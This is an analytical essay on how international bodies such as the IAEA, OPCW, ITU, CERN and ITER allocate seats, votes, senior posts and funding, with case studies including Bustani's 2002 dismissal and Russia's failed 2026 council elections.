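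Of the 23 board members that commented, 20 supported the Western-backed text and three, all from the Soviet bloc, preferred the Soviet one. The conference adopted the Western-backed text in 1970 by 54 votes to nine, with 13 abstentions. When it came into force in 1973, the board grew to 34 members, four of them from the Soviet bloc. West Germany and Italy gained places among the most advanced states, and Poland and Czechoslovakia lost the special position that Moscow had defended in New York.

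This episode counts against the idea that the founders' bargain held because rivals had written it. Once the board became more important, members friendly to one side rewrote a part of the formula that the other side valued. The change was not bloc capture, because it followed the agreed procedure and most members that voted wanted it. But the rules did not prevent a large coalition from changing the division of seats in its own favour.

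China's arrival was much easier. In 1984 the board unanimously recommended, without discussion, adding another "most advanced" seat for China. The amendment took effect in 1990, though China had a seat from 1984, and the board has had 35 members since.

Developing countries had by then spent seven years asking for more elected seats. In 1977 Africa had 25 of the agency's 109 members (23%) but only 15% of the board. The United States, Canada and several others argued that the board was already large enough, and the conference kept asking for more consultations. Belgium said in 1985 that no plan had a chance unless it preserved the "blocking third", a group large enough to stop a decision that needs a two-thirds majority, which is 12 votes on a 35-seat board.

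In 1999 the conference finally approved an amendment setting the board at 43 seats, but it is still not in force. Two-thirds of the agency's members must formally accept it, so a government that does nothing has the same effect as one that refuses. Membership has also grown faster than acceptances. The amendment needed 96 acceptances in 2007 and 120 in 2025, when it had 68.

The amendment also has the condition that every member must belong to one of the eight regions, on a list that both the board and the conference approve by 90% of those voting. If all 181 members voted, 19 could defeat the list. The condition grew out of the dispute over Israel's place in the agency, in which Arab governments did not want Israel in the Middle East and South Asia group before a peace settlement. Mayhew found that nobody has adopted such a list, and some governments told him that even the existence of a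 draft was too sensitive to discuss.

States that belong to no regional group cannot stand for election to the board. Kazakhstan tried for more than thirty years to join a group. In 2025 it threatened to contest a seat that the Far East group had expected to give to the Philippines, and the group then admitted Kazakhstan. Twelve states still have no group.

The board has become less representative. It seated 23 of about 60 members in 1957 (38%), 34 of 103 in 1973 (33%), and seats 35 of 181 today (19%). Iran has complained of the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of technically advanced states. Founders who make their charter hard to amend protect the existing balance against a future majority, even one with a fair case for change.

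### What different voting rules stop and let through

The other bodies took different routes, and simple arithmetic shows who can stop what. The figures below assume that every member votes.

| Body and type of decision | Votes needed to pass | Votes that can block |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA board, most decisions | 18 of 35 | 18 |
| IAEA board, budget | 24 of 35 | 12 |
| OPCW council, matters of substance | 28 of 41 | 14 |
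| CERN council, most decisions | 13 of 25 | 13 |
| ITU conference, most decisions | 98 of 194 | 97 |
| ITER council, largest decisions | 7 of 7 | 1 |

The IAEA counts only votes for and against, so if 12 of the board's 35 members abstain, 12 of the remaining 23 can carry an ordinary decision. This makes it hard for a minority to stop the board from acting. It also lets governments abstain when they dislike a decision but do not want to defend the country it concerns. The drawback is that about a third of the board can commit the agency to something controversial.

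At the OPCW, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires two-thirds of all council members for matters of substance, so an abstention or an empty chair has the same effect as a vote against. Suppose 20 members support a proposal, five oppose it and 16 abstain. The proposal would pass easily under the IAEA's rule for ordinary decisions, but it would fail at the OPCW by eight votes. (Stopping a short-notice inspection needs an even higher majority.)

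The OPCW's seats are also spread so that no region can block a decision alone. Africa and Asia have nine each, Latin America and the Caribbean seven, Eastern Europe five, and a group of Western European and other states ten. The last seat alternates between Asia and Latin America and the Caribbean. Blocking a decision takes 14 votes, which must come from at least two regions, and passing one takes 28, from at least three. Even if the United States, Russia and China all sat on the council and agreed, they would need 11 more votes to block a decision.

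That protects well against capture by one member but less well against deadlock, since 14 members with different motives can stop a decision without agreeing on an alternative.

CERN gives Germany and Estonia one vote each, though Germany pays far more. Thirteen members can decide most questions, but admitting a new member requires everyone's consent. No large state can take control through its vote, but a majority of small contributors could in principle approve projects that the large ones would have to pay for. Members have accepted the rule more easily because they want broadly similar things from the laboratory.

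The ITU also gives every member one vote, but it has 194 members whose interests differ far more. No single power can pass or block a decision alone, but a coalition of 98 can, even if it includes none of the countries with the largest telecommunications industries. In practice, the union's preference for consensus reduces such a coalition's power. One vote per state protects a body from its strongest member, but not from a large group that agrees in advance how to vote.

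ITER's rule comes closest to allocating votes by money. Its founding agreement ties votes to contributions but leaves the exact weights and the required majority to the council's rules of procedure. Europe pays about five-elevenths of construction costs, and each of the other six members pays about one-eleventh. If votes followed those shares, Europe would have five votes out of 11 and the others one each.

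Under a simple majority, Europe would need only one partner to pass a decision, which takes six votes, or to block one, because the other six members have six votes between them. The other six can divide between yes and no in 64 ways, and Europe's vote would settle the result in 62 of them, all except the two in which the six agree. A member with 45% of the votes would thus come close to controlling ordinary decisions, as long as the others did not unite against it.

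With a two-thirds majority, a decision would need eight of the 11 votes. Europe could then block any decision alone, because the other members have only six votes, but it would need three partners to pass one. Europe cannot pass a decision alone under either majority, and it can block one alone only if the council requires two-thirds.

These weights matter less than they seem to, because ITER's members must agree unanimously on its largest decisions, including the choice of director-general, the overall budget and changes to how they share the costs. Russia or India can block these decisions as easily as Europe can. Unanimity prevents capture by formal vote, but it also lets any member hold up the project to get something it wants.

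How hostile the founders were to each other does not explain these differences. ITER's members probably wanted vetoes because they were committing billions to a joint project and could not withdraw without large losses. States seem to demand a veto when they could lose a lot from a decision, and to accept majority voting when they think they can ignore the result.

### Russia's lost seats

The rules for choosing a council's members can matter as much as its voting rules, as Russia has found since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

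At the ITU's 2022 conference in Bucharest, Russia lost the council seat that it, and the Soviet Union before it, had held since 1947. It also lost its place on the board that handles disputes over radio frequencies. ComNews' *Агония в Дохе. Почему Россия проиграла борьбу за выборные должности в МСЭ* (2026), a report by the editor of a Russian trade publication, describes Russia's attempt to win both back at the conference in Doha in November 2026. About a thousand delegates came to Russia's campaign lunch, but Russia did not get the votes it needed.

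Russia's candidate for the Radio Regulations Board of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) lost with 58 votes, while Azerbaijan's received 111 and Kazakhstan's 70, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Loses UN Telecoms Agency Leadership Vote* (2026). Russia also failed to win a seat on the ITU Council, receiving 72 votes, according to EconoTimes' *Russia Fails to Win ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board Seats* (2026). Its next chance to win a seat on either body is in 2030.

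Russia first lost an election to the OPCW's Executive Council in November 2023. It lost for the fourth year in a row on 24 November 2026, receiving 46 votes, while Poland won a seat with 117 and Estonia with 111. The figures come from Ukraine's foreign ministry, as reported in UNN's *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО* (2026).

Vladimir Tarabrin, Russia's representative at the OPCW, objected that states with shared military and political interests now held more than a third of the council. He told the conference that this bloc would lead the council and could change the convention's provisions to suit itself, Alexander Telyashev reported for Russian state media in *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом* (2026). He also called the ballot unfair because it forced Russia and its supporters to vote for their opponents. The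 Soviet Union made a similar complaint about the IAEA in 1961.

Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, replied that a state that systematically violates the convention and uses banned chemicals as a means of aggression cannot oversee its implementation. On this view, members were judging Russia's conduct rather than helping an alliance take over.

Tarabrin's point about the third of the council has some force. More than a third of the 41 seats means at least 14, exactly enough to block any decision of substance if the allies holding them always voted together. Passing one takes 28 votes, so they would need up to 14 more. Tarabrin's description fits NATO, to which Poland and Estonia both belong. NATO members can sit on the council only through the Western and Eastern European groups, which have 15 seats between them. Even if NATO members filled all 15, they would be 13 votes short of the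 28 needed.

The claim about rewriting the convention is wrong, because the council cannot amend it. Only a special conference of all the parties can do that, and a single vote against defeats an amendment. Russia can therefore block an amendment whether or not it sits on the council.

The ballot rules do not explain Russia's defeat either. If every voter had to name two of the three candidates, as the complaint implies, the totals mean that 137 states voted. The 46 that chose Russia had to give their other vote to Poland or Estonia, and the remaining 91 named both. Even without the votes of Russia's supporters, each winner would have beaten Russia by 91 to 46.

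Russia's better argument is that, under the convention, one of Eastern Europe's five seats should "as a rule" go to the country with the region's most significant chemical industry, and Russia has a strong claim to be that country. The drafters wanted the states with the most facilities to inspect to help run the inspections. Repeatedly passing over Russia is hard to reconcile with that expectation, although "as a rule" allows exceptions.

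An election by the whole membership can hardly count as bloc capture on this definition, since a bloc has to override most of the other members. These elections have happened repeatedly and they suit Russia's opponents. Whether they depart from the mandate is debatable because of the provision on chemical industry. But the result plainly matched what most of the voting members wanted. NATO has 32 members, so at least 59 of the 91 states that named both Poland and Estonia came from outside it. Capture could still appear in the council's later decisions, if 14 allies kept blocking what most members wanted or recruited enough partners to distort the OPCW's work.

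The ITU results also make a takeover by one alliance a less likely explanation. The radio board seats went to Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan, neither of which is in NATO, and Kazakhstan is a military ally of Russia. One UN diplomat told Reuters that Russia's chances in such elections were rising because some governments wanted to restore trade and security ties with Russia and were reluctant to oppose it openly. That votes can shift for these reasons suggests governments were voting more on their own views of Russia than out of loyalty to a bloc.

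At the IAEA, by contrast, the outgoing board designates Russia as one of the most advanced nuclear states, so Russia does not have to face a vote of the whole membership to keep its seat. The 1956 formula gave Moscow no veto, but it made removing Moscow from the board very hard for other members. The OPCW's founders did not guarantee a seat to any named country or to the most powerful ones, so a large enough majority can keep a founding rival off the council for years.

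A state with a guaranteed seat keeps its vote even when the body is investigating its conduct or that of its friends. Without a guaranteed seat, a great power may end up paying for an inspectorate and accepting its inspectors while others decide what the inspectors do. When Russia lost its council seat, it lost only one vote out of 41, but it also lost its place in the bargaining before a vote, where a member can often get a text changed without blocking it.

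## Choosing and protecting the head and senior staff

A government that cannot win votes on a body's board may get more of what it wants by influencing the head, who plans the work, hires the staff and drafts the budget. The OPCW's charter, like the IAEA's, bars governments from instructing or influencing the head. In April 2002, the United States still persuaded the OPCW's members to dismiss their director-general with three years of the term left.

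### The campaign against José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first director-general in May 1997. In May 2000 the members renewed his appointment by acclamation, a year early, for a second term ending in May 2005. In February 2001 Colin Powell, the new American secretary of state, wrote to him to praise the organisation's work, and in May the American representative publicly thanked Bustani for his work.

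By January 2002 Washington wanted Bustani gone. He described what happened next in letters to foreign ministers, which the OPCW circulated in its *Note by the Director-General* (2002). American officials first asked Brazil to recall him, although he did not work for the Brazilian government. Brazil declined. On 28 February they asked him directly to resign, and he also declined. John Bolton, then an American under secretary of state, also went to The Hague to press him. Bolton later confirmed this to The New York Times and said he had offered Bustani "a gracious and dignified exit". The Star-Advertiser carried the newspaper's 2013 account as *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*.

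The stated reason for removing Bustani was bad management. In *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*, the American representative, Mahley (2002), accused him of overspending in 2000, giving the Executive Council unreliable financial information, treating it with disdain and making arbitrary staffing decisions. A State Department spokesman quoted in *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) said the OPCW was then carrying out only 55% of its planned inspections. Washington also alleged that Bustani had threatened punitive inspections of industrial sites in five countries that had complained to him. One American official told Brugger that the last straw was Bustani's attempt to remove his deputy, John Gee, an Australian.

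Bustani wrote that there were too few inspections because the members had approved budgets too small for the work. The United States, he wrote, had insisted on the low ceiling while owing €1.6 million itself. Auditors had found no mismanagement, and the officials in charge of finance had all been Americans nominated by Washington. He offered to submit to an independent inquiry, but the United States refused. The members therefore had to vote without an impartial finding on the charges, though the refusal doesn't show that the charges were false.

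Bustani said the campaign was about Iraq. He told The New York Times that Iraq and Libya had indicated in late 2001 that they wanted to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, and that his inspectors were planning to visit Iraq in January 2002. His experts believed that Iraq no longer had chemical weapons. If inspectors had confirmed this, it would have undermined a main American argument for war.

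Bolton said Bustani "made that argument after we invaded", but documents from 2002 show that Iraq was already part of the dispute. Bolton's office complained that March that Bustani was seeking an "inappropriate role" there, and in April Bustani told the members that he was under attack for trying to bring Iraq into the convention, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002). He did not say in that speech that Washington feared what inspectors would find.

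The most useful accounts come from two officials who worked with Bolton and spoke to the Associated Press in 2005, in a report carried by the Sun Journal. Ralph Earle, a veteran arms negotiator, said he and others had become unhappy with Bustani's management and his habit of acting alone. Avis Bohlen, one of Bolton's deputies, said the idea of removing Bustani did not start with Bolton, but the Iraq initiative "made Bolton decide he had to go". Both thought that recruiting new members was part of Bustani's job, but that he should have consulted Washington. Their accounts suggest that the complaints about management were real and that Iraq prompted the campaign to remove him.

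Bustani himself also appears to have bargained under pressure. On 5 April he wrote to all the members that he would give no special treatment to the largest contributors. On the same day, according to Mahley, he privately offered to replace Gee with an American "freely chosen by the United States" if the two sides could avoid a vote. The United States refused and read parts of the offer aloud at the conference. If Mahley quoted the offer fairly, the threat of dismissal had already led Bustani to offer a senior post to the government threatening him.

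### How 48 votes out of 145 were enough

The United States first tried the Executive Council, where its motion of no confidence needed 28 votes. On 21 March, 17 members voted for the motion, five voted against it and 18 abstained. The United States then called for a special session of all the members, which required the support of one-third of them.

The council requires the votes of two-thirds of all its members to pass a proposal, but the conference requires only two-thirds of those present and voting, so an abstention in the conference does not count against a proposal. Bustani explained this to foreign ministers three weeks beforehand and warned that any government wanting to keep him would have to vote no.

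On 22 April the conference dismissed him by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. The OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002) lists how each country voted. The 48 were mostly European states and other American allies, but also included India. Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia voted against. France abstained, as did most of the African, Arab and Latin American states taking part.

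The 48 votes to remove Bustani came from a third of the organisation's 145 members. With only seven votes against, 14 in favour would have been enough under the conference's rule. The council's rule would have required 97. Under the conference's rule, 18 of the 43 abstaining governments would have had to vote openly against the United States to save Bustani.

Governments had a financial reason not to back Bustani. The United States was responsible for 22% of the budget, and an OPCW official told Brugger that it had made implicit threats to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. Diplomats told The New York Times that Washington had also warned that Japan and others would do the same. Bustani put the American contribution for 2002 at €12 million, half of which had already been paid. "Is the OPCW's independence this cheap?" he asked the conference. We cannot tell from the record of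 the vote how many governments acted out of fear for the budget and how many had lost patience with him.

Russia and China had the strongest interest in keeping Washington from controlling the OPCW, and both opposed the dismissal of its chief inspector. But they had only two of the 55 votes that counted. The founders had negotiated for years over who could inspect whom, but they had given themselves no special say over such a dismissal.

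### The missing rule and the late ruling

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members appoint a director-general for four years, renewable once. The convention has no provision for ending the appointment early. In a March 2002 opinion circulated with an OPCW *Note by the Director-General* (2002), the OPCW's legal adviser concluded that members therefore could not do so. The organisation later argued that they could, because the conference's general powers over the secretariat were enough and a loss of confidence was a legitimate reason.

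The charter therefore listed no grounds for removal, required no special majority and gave no right to a hearing. It also did not provide for an independent body to examine the charges before the vote.

Bustani appealed his dismissal to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization in Geneva, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW replied that the dismissal was a political decision and outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. The judges rejected this argument, holding that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision even when the body's highest organ makes it for political reasons.

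In *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered on 16 July 2003, the Administrative Tribunal accepted that members had convened the session correctly and that the conference had broad powers. But it found the stated reasons for dismissing Bustani "extremely vague" and held that he had received no procedural protection. It reasoned that letting members dismiss a head at will would expose international officials to pressure and political change. Dismissal might be justified in exceptional cases of grave misconduct, but only after the head had been able to present a defence to an independent and impartial body.

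The tribunal set the dismissal aside and awarded Bustani his lost salary up to May 2005, €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. The ruling came 450 days after the vote, when Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina had been director-general for almost a year, with a term running to July 2006. Bustani had not asked for his job back. An order to reinstate him would have left the OPCW with two lawful heads, so a ruling could have protected the office only if it had come before Pfirter was appointed.

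Some members resisted even paying the damages. In October 2003 the conference took note of the judgment, told the OPCW's lawyers to seek a settlement and reserved the right to challenge the damages, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Eighth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2003). Brazil protested that international law required immediate payment, according to an American diplomatic cable published by Scoop as *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*. The American ambassador replied that it would be imprudent to pay before trying to reduce the sum.

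Damages of this size are a weak deterrent. Before the 2002 vote, members estimated that ending the appointment would cost about €217,000. Even an award several times larger would have been small compared with the American contribution.

The members did not fill the gap when they appointed Pfirter. The OPCW's *Terms of Appointment of the Director-General* (2002) set out the salary, the housing allowance and the notice required before resigning, but included nothing on removal or appeal. When the members reappointed him in 2005, the OPCW again relied on terms set at the special session.

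### Why Mohamed ElBaradei survived

The Soviet Union helped found the IAEA but could not choose its head. It objected to the first director-general, the American congressman Sterling Cole, and to the second, the Swedish physicist Sigvard Eklund, but both were appointed. Eklund took over in 1961 and stayed for twenty years. Moscow tolerated this partly because the director-general answered to a board on which the Soviet Union had a permanent seat.

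In 2005 the United States opposed a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei, an Egyptian lawyer who had led the International Atomic Energy Agency since 1997. It cited his positions on Iran's nuclear programme and on the inspections in Iraq before the 2003 invasion, where the agency had found no sign of a revived weapons programme. It also said that heads of international organisations should serve no more than two terms.

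The campaign had begun the year before. *IAEA Leader's Phone Tapped* (Linzer, 2004) reported that American officials had transcripts of dozens of ElBaradei's phone calls with Iranian diplomats and were searching them for material to use against him. They also looked for someone to run against him, but according to Pomper's *ElBaradei Set to Win Third Term*, nobody would once France, Germany and several developing countries had made their support for ElBaradei clear. An American policymaker complained to The Washington Post that "everyone turned us down, even the Brits" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *ElBaradei to get Third Term*).

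By April 2005 the United States appeared to be the only one of the IAEA board's 35 members against reappointing Mohamed ElBaradei as director general, and the board postponed its decision until June to avoid a confrontation, according to JURIST's *IAEA postpones decision on ElBaradei reappointment after US voices opposition* (2005). On 13 June the board recommended him by consensus, with American support.

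The voting rules do not explain why Washington won in The Hague and lost in Vienna. By custom, a candidate for the IAEA post who gets less than two-thirds of the board's votes stands aside. The United States could therefore have blocked ElBaradei with the help of 11 other members, according to Arms Control Today's *ElBaradei Unopposed for Third Term*. In The Hague, where seven members voted against it, it had needed 13 others. Washington thus needed about the same number of supporters in each case, but 47 members joined it in The Hague and apparently none did in Vienna.

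ElBaradei's expiring term doesn't explain why he kept his post either. Refusing to renew an appointment is normally easier than cutting one short, because nobody has to prove misconduct or break a contract, so he was in the weaker legal position of the two.

Britain voted against Bustani in 2002 but would not help the United States remove ElBaradei. France abstained on Bustani and backed ElBaradei. Between the two campaigns, the United States had invaded Iraq and failed to find the weapons it had described, which made ElBaradei more credible and Washington less so. Britain, France and Germany were also negotiating with Iran and had good reason to keep an experienced head in place.

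Money probably mattered too. The OPCW was already cutting inspections for lack of cash, so losing the United States, its largest contributor, could have crippled it. The United States also paid about a quarter of the IAEA's budget, which in principle gave it similar leverage there. But it wanted IAEA inspectors to keep working in Iran, so cutting the agency's funding would have damaged its own policy. Bustani thought that a little-known organisation was an easy place to set a precedent, and far fewer people followed the OPCW than the IAEA.

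Rivalry between Washington and Moscow shaped the charters of both bodies, so it cannot explain the difference. The difference fits better with the view that a body's independence depends on which strong members it has at the time. When the United States attacked a head, the strong members that mattered were American allies, and Russia's vote could not protect Bustani without theirs.

Washington may still have wanted something in return for accepting ElBaradei's reappointment in 2005. A Western diplomat quoted in Dawn's *ElBaradei reappointed head of IAEA* said that Washington gave its support in exchange for what it hoped would be a tougher line on Iran. Asked about a deal, ElBaradei told reporters that the Americans had joined the consensus because the overwhelming majority of the board wanted him, according to a transcript published by the IAEA. The diplomat's account doesn't show that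 ElBaradei promised anything, but members can ask for something when a head needs their approval for another term.

### The cables about Yukiya Amano

Helping a friendly candidate win is less visible than removing a hostile one. When ElBaradei stepped down in 2009, the United States favoured Yukiya Amano, Japan's ambassador to the agency, over South Africa's Abdul Samad Minty. Amano won only after several rounds of voting. In an October 2009 cable, which WikiLeaks published the following year, American diplomats reported that Amano had assured their ambassador he was on Washington's side on every important strategic question, including senior appointments and Iran. He also said he would need to make some concessions to developing countries.

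The cable is good evidence of what the Americans believed they had gained but weaker evidence of what Amano went on to do, because diplomats like to report success to their capital and a newly elected head has reason to flatter the agency's largest contributor. It was also written before he took office, so it cannot contain the evidence needed to show capture, which is decisions he made against the agency's mandate to suit Washington.

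If he meant what he reportedly said, though, none of the formal safeguards would have caught it. He had accepted no instruction, and the board had chosen him under its usual rules. It reappointed him by acclamation in March 2013, when he ran unopposed, according to Arms Control Today's *Amano Endorsed for Second IAEA Term*. This would be the informal influence that Stone describes at the International Monetary Fund, except that the strongest member would have secured it during the selection, without needing to apply pressure later.

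### Contested elections at the ITU

At the ITU, all member states directly elect the secretary-general, who can serve at most two four-year terms. The post recently passed from a Chinese national to an American. By contrast, since Cole left the IAEA in 1961, neither it nor the OPCW has had a head from the United States, Russia or China. The OPCW appointed its latest director-general, the Swiss diplomat Sabrina Dallafior, without objection for a term starting in July 2026, according to China Daily.

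Houlin Zhao, a Chinese engineer and long-serving ITU official, led the union from 2015 to 2022. Western critics accused him of favouring China. They pointed out that he had publicly defended Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, against American security warnings and had supported the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. While he was in office, Huawei and other Chinese organisations brought the union a plan to redesign the internet's basic protocols, which critics feared would make government control easier.

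Zhao's remarks about Huawei were hard to reconcile with the neutrality expected of an international official. But the secretary-general does not write the union's technical standards. Members and companies negotiate them in study groups, and the Chinese plan for new protocols was not adopted. There is therefore some support for the accusation that Zhao was partial, but much less for the claim that China was directing the union's decisions.

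In 2022, the United States and Russia openly competed to lead the International Telecommunication Union. At the election in Bucharest, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American who ran the union's development bureau, stood against Rashid Ismailov, a former Russian deputy communications minister. The vote came seven months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the two governments also disagreed about the internet. The United States wanted companies, technical groups and governments to go on running it together, while Russia and China wanted governments to have more control. Bogdan-Martin won easily.

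The ITU's Secretary-General was re-elected unopposed in Doha in November 2026. She received 164 of the 173 votes cast, according to *ITU Secretary-General reelected for second term* (Gulf Times, 2026), and her new term will run to the end of 2030. Members also chose a deputy from Bahrain and bureau directors from Japan, France and Estonia. Alexander, a former American official who managed the United States' withdrawal from oversight of ICANN, writes in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (2026) that the result leaves democratic nations in control of the union's leadership. That description fits Bahrain poorly. Estonia's candidate unseated the Zimbabwean head of the development bureau, leaving no African in the five top posts.

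An alliance that filled all the senior posts could steer a body without winning votes on its council. The ITU is not quite in that position, because China kept its places on both the council and the radio board, and the two-term limit requires Bogdan-Martin to leave after 2030. She may also have run unopposed for an innocent reason, since a popular incumbent entitled to one more term often deters challengers. Still, an election with one candidate gives members little chance to bargain over what the winner will do.

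### Reserved posts and the Ferapontov appointment

Governments often settle for a share of the jobs below the head. A reserved post is a senior job that by custom goes to a national of a particular state. The IAEA's Statute reserves no posts. Competence and integrity are its main test for hiring, though the head must also give due regard to members' contributions. In practice, a Russian has run the agency's Department of Nuclear Energy since at least 2015. At the OPCW, successive Americans managed the finances during Bustani's time, and the director of administration was still an American in 2003.

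The custom appeals to rivals because each can expect to have someone inside who understands how the secretariat works and would notice if it began to favour the other side. But the head cannot freely choose the best person, and the person chosen may feel that the job depends on their home government.

The nuclear energy post became vacant in September 2026, when the IAEA suspended Mikhail Chudakov, a former official of Russia's state nuclear company Rosatom. The suspension followed an ethics investigation into a book he had published under a pseudonym, which contained derogatory remarks about women and sexual minorities, according to *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and EU outcry* (Digges, 2026). Greenpeace had called for his suspension in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, because of his links with the Russian nuclear industry, but the IAEA did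 not suspend him over those links.

On 16 November the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi of Argentina, told the board in a note that he intended to replace Chudakov with another Russian, Alexey Ferapontov. In the same note he proposed an American to head the Department of Management, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Ukraine criticizes IAEA plan to appoint sanctioned Russian official to senior post* (2026). The Statute gives the director general power to appoint staff, so Grossi did not need the board's approval, though the board could discuss his choice.

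Ferapontov is deputy head of Rostekhnadzor, Russia's nuclear regulator. Ukraine sanctioned him in February 2023 over Russian efforts to legitimise the seizure of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian forces have occupied since March 2022. Rostekhnadzor has since issued Russian operating licences for three of the plant's six reactors. Greenpeace says Ferapontov made an official visit there in April 2024.

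Ukraine's foreign minister called the appointment "categorically unacceptable". On 24 November, the country's foreign and energy ministries demanded that Grossi reverse it, arguing that it broke the agency's requirements for integrity and independence. The European Union expressed regret and described Russia's participation in international forums as part of an attempt to make its standing look normal again. Russia's deputy representative in Vienna had already said Grossi had approved the appointment and that Ferapontov would arrive in early 2027.

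Grossi defended Ferapontov's appointment as an ordinary staffing decision. "I'm not appointing a country, I am not appointing a policy," he told reporters. He described Ferapontov as a well-known expert in nuclear safety and security and noted that a Russian had held the post before.

This defence justifies choosing a Russian better than it justifies choosing this one. The custom required Grossi, at most, to find a qualified Russian. He did not have to pick a senior official of the regulator that had licensed reactors at a seized plant, while the agency was dealing with the consequences of the seizure. However, the Department of Nuclear Energy supports the use of nuclear power and does not run the agency's inspections, so a biased official there could do less harm than one in the safeguards department.

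Grossi is also a candidate in the deadlocked race for UN secretary-general. Russia can veto any candidate in the Security Council, so he has a personal reason not to offend Moscow. Alexander Nikitin, a nuclear expert at the environmental group Bellona, told Digges that some experts had suggested the appointment was part of a deal.

Nobody has produced evidence of a deal. The custom would have pushed even a director general with no UN ambitions towards a Russian candidate. The United States also has a veto, and its candidate for the management post appeared in the same note. Proving a deal would require more specific evidence, such as messages linking Russia's vote to the appointment, or signs that Grossi passed over a stronger and less controversial Russian at Moscow's request. But a head who is asking governments for another job will struggle to convince Ukraine, or anyone else, that this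 did not affect the appointment.

### Terms, dismissal and the next job

A single long term would remove one source of pressure, because the director-general would have no renewal vote to win and members could not offer their support in return for a favour. But the body would lose good heads along with bad ones, and would have no routine way to replace a mediocre one early. The OPCW and ITU allow one renewal, while the IAEA's Statute sets no limit, so Eklund could stay for twenty years and ElBaradei could seek a third term.

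A single term would not have helped Bustani, because his opponents removed him before his term ended. To protect against early removal, a charter needs to state the grounds for dismissal. The tribunal's approach would limit these to something like grave misconduct, and incapacity is an obvious addition. Governments may reply that a head is also a political figure who cannot work without their trust, which is close to what the OPCW argued. *Casenote*, a legal commentary on the judgment, likewise stresses that a chief administrative officer has a role besides that of employee.

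A charter can accommodate that argument without making it easy for one member to exploit. It could allow a vote of no confidence but require the support of two-thirds of all members, so that abstentions no longer help the side seeking dismissal. In 2002 that would have meant 97 votes, twice as many as the United States got. The risk is that a bad head could stay until the end of the term if a third of the members supported them or were merely absent.

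The hearing has to come before the dismissal takes effect. Members could suspend a head on full pay, let the deputy take over, and give an independent panel a fixed period, such as 60 days, to decide whether the charges meet the charter's grounds. In Bustani's case, 94 days passed between the vote and Pfirter's appointment, so a 60-day panel could have finished before the post was filled. The usual route, an appeal after dismissal, is still slow. In February 2026 the same tribunal ordered the World Trade Organization to compensate two deputy heads whose contracts its director-general had ended in 2021 (Kanth 2026, *ILO tribunal rules against WTO in ex-DDGs contract dispute*).

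Rules on later office are the least developed of these protections. In 1946 the UN General Assembly said that members should not offer a retiring secretary-general a government post, at least immediately, if confidential knowledge from the old job could embarrass other members. That advice does not cover a serving head who is campaigning for another international post, as Grossi is. A stricter charter could require a head to step aside on becoming a candidate for any office that a member can veto, or bar the head from running for one until a year or two after leaving. Either rule would deter some ambitious and capable people, so the body might have to offer a longer term or a better pension to attract them.

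## Paying for the body and sharing out its work

Even a body whose director-general nobody can dismiss needs money every year, and in most bodies governments supply it. The United States threatened to withhold its dues as part of the campaign against Bustani at the OPCW. How much such a threat matters depends on how the body is funded. Its members may pay compulsory dues, make gifts, choose their own shares, or contribute equipment they build at home, and it may also charge fees to the companies it oversees.

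### If the largest payer stops paying

The IAEA and the OPCW rely mainly on assessed contributions, the shares of the budget that members must pay. Both start from the United Nations scale, which broadly follows national income and caps any one country's share at 22%. They then adjust it slightly because their membership differs from the UN's. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) proposes raising the top payer's basic rate to 25% for 2026 and charging most other members about 4% less than their UN rate.

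The table compares these basic rates with the shares in the OPCW's *Scale of Assessments for 2026* (2025). The IAEA figures for countries other than the United States are their UN rates multiplied by the agency's adjustment factor of 0.962.

| Member | IAEA basic rate | OPCW share | OPCW dues |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.0% | 22.0% | €17.6 million |
| China | 19.2% | 20.2% | €16.2 million |
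| Japan | 6.7% | 7.0% | €5.6 million |
| Germany | 5.5% | 5.8% | €4.6 million |
| Russia | 2.0% | 2.1% | €1.7 million |

If the United States paid nothing for 2026, the OPCW would lose €17.6 million of the €80.0 million due from its members. The other 192 would have to pay 28% more to fill the gap. If China stopped paying too, the loss would be €33.8 million, and the rest would have to pay 73% more. At the IAEA, a quarter of the €439 million in dues is about €110 million, or nearly two-thirds of what the agency plans to collect for safeguards. (The American bill is in fact a little higher, because 32 members cover part of the safeguards costs of the others.)

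Russia has much less to withhold than the United States, so the two founding rivals now have very unequal financial leverage over these bodies. The 15% ceiling on contributions that Soviet negotiators proposed for the IAEA in 1956 would have narrowed the gap. Under that ceiling, the agency would lose about €66 million if the United States didn't pay for a year, but the other members together would pay 13% more every year.

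Under both charters, a member loses its vote once it owes as much as its dues for the previous two years. This is a weak penalty for the United States, the largest payer, because its influence over either body comes far more from its money than from its vote. It could also owe almost €35 million at the OPCW, or about €220 million at the IAEA, before losing that vote.

Debts this large do occur. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) also charges the United States 22%, and on 31 August 2026 the United States owed it $156.2 million plus €102.0 million, according to the FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026). More than half of that debt dated from 2025 or earlier. Britain had not paid anything for 2026 by then either, but it had no older debts.

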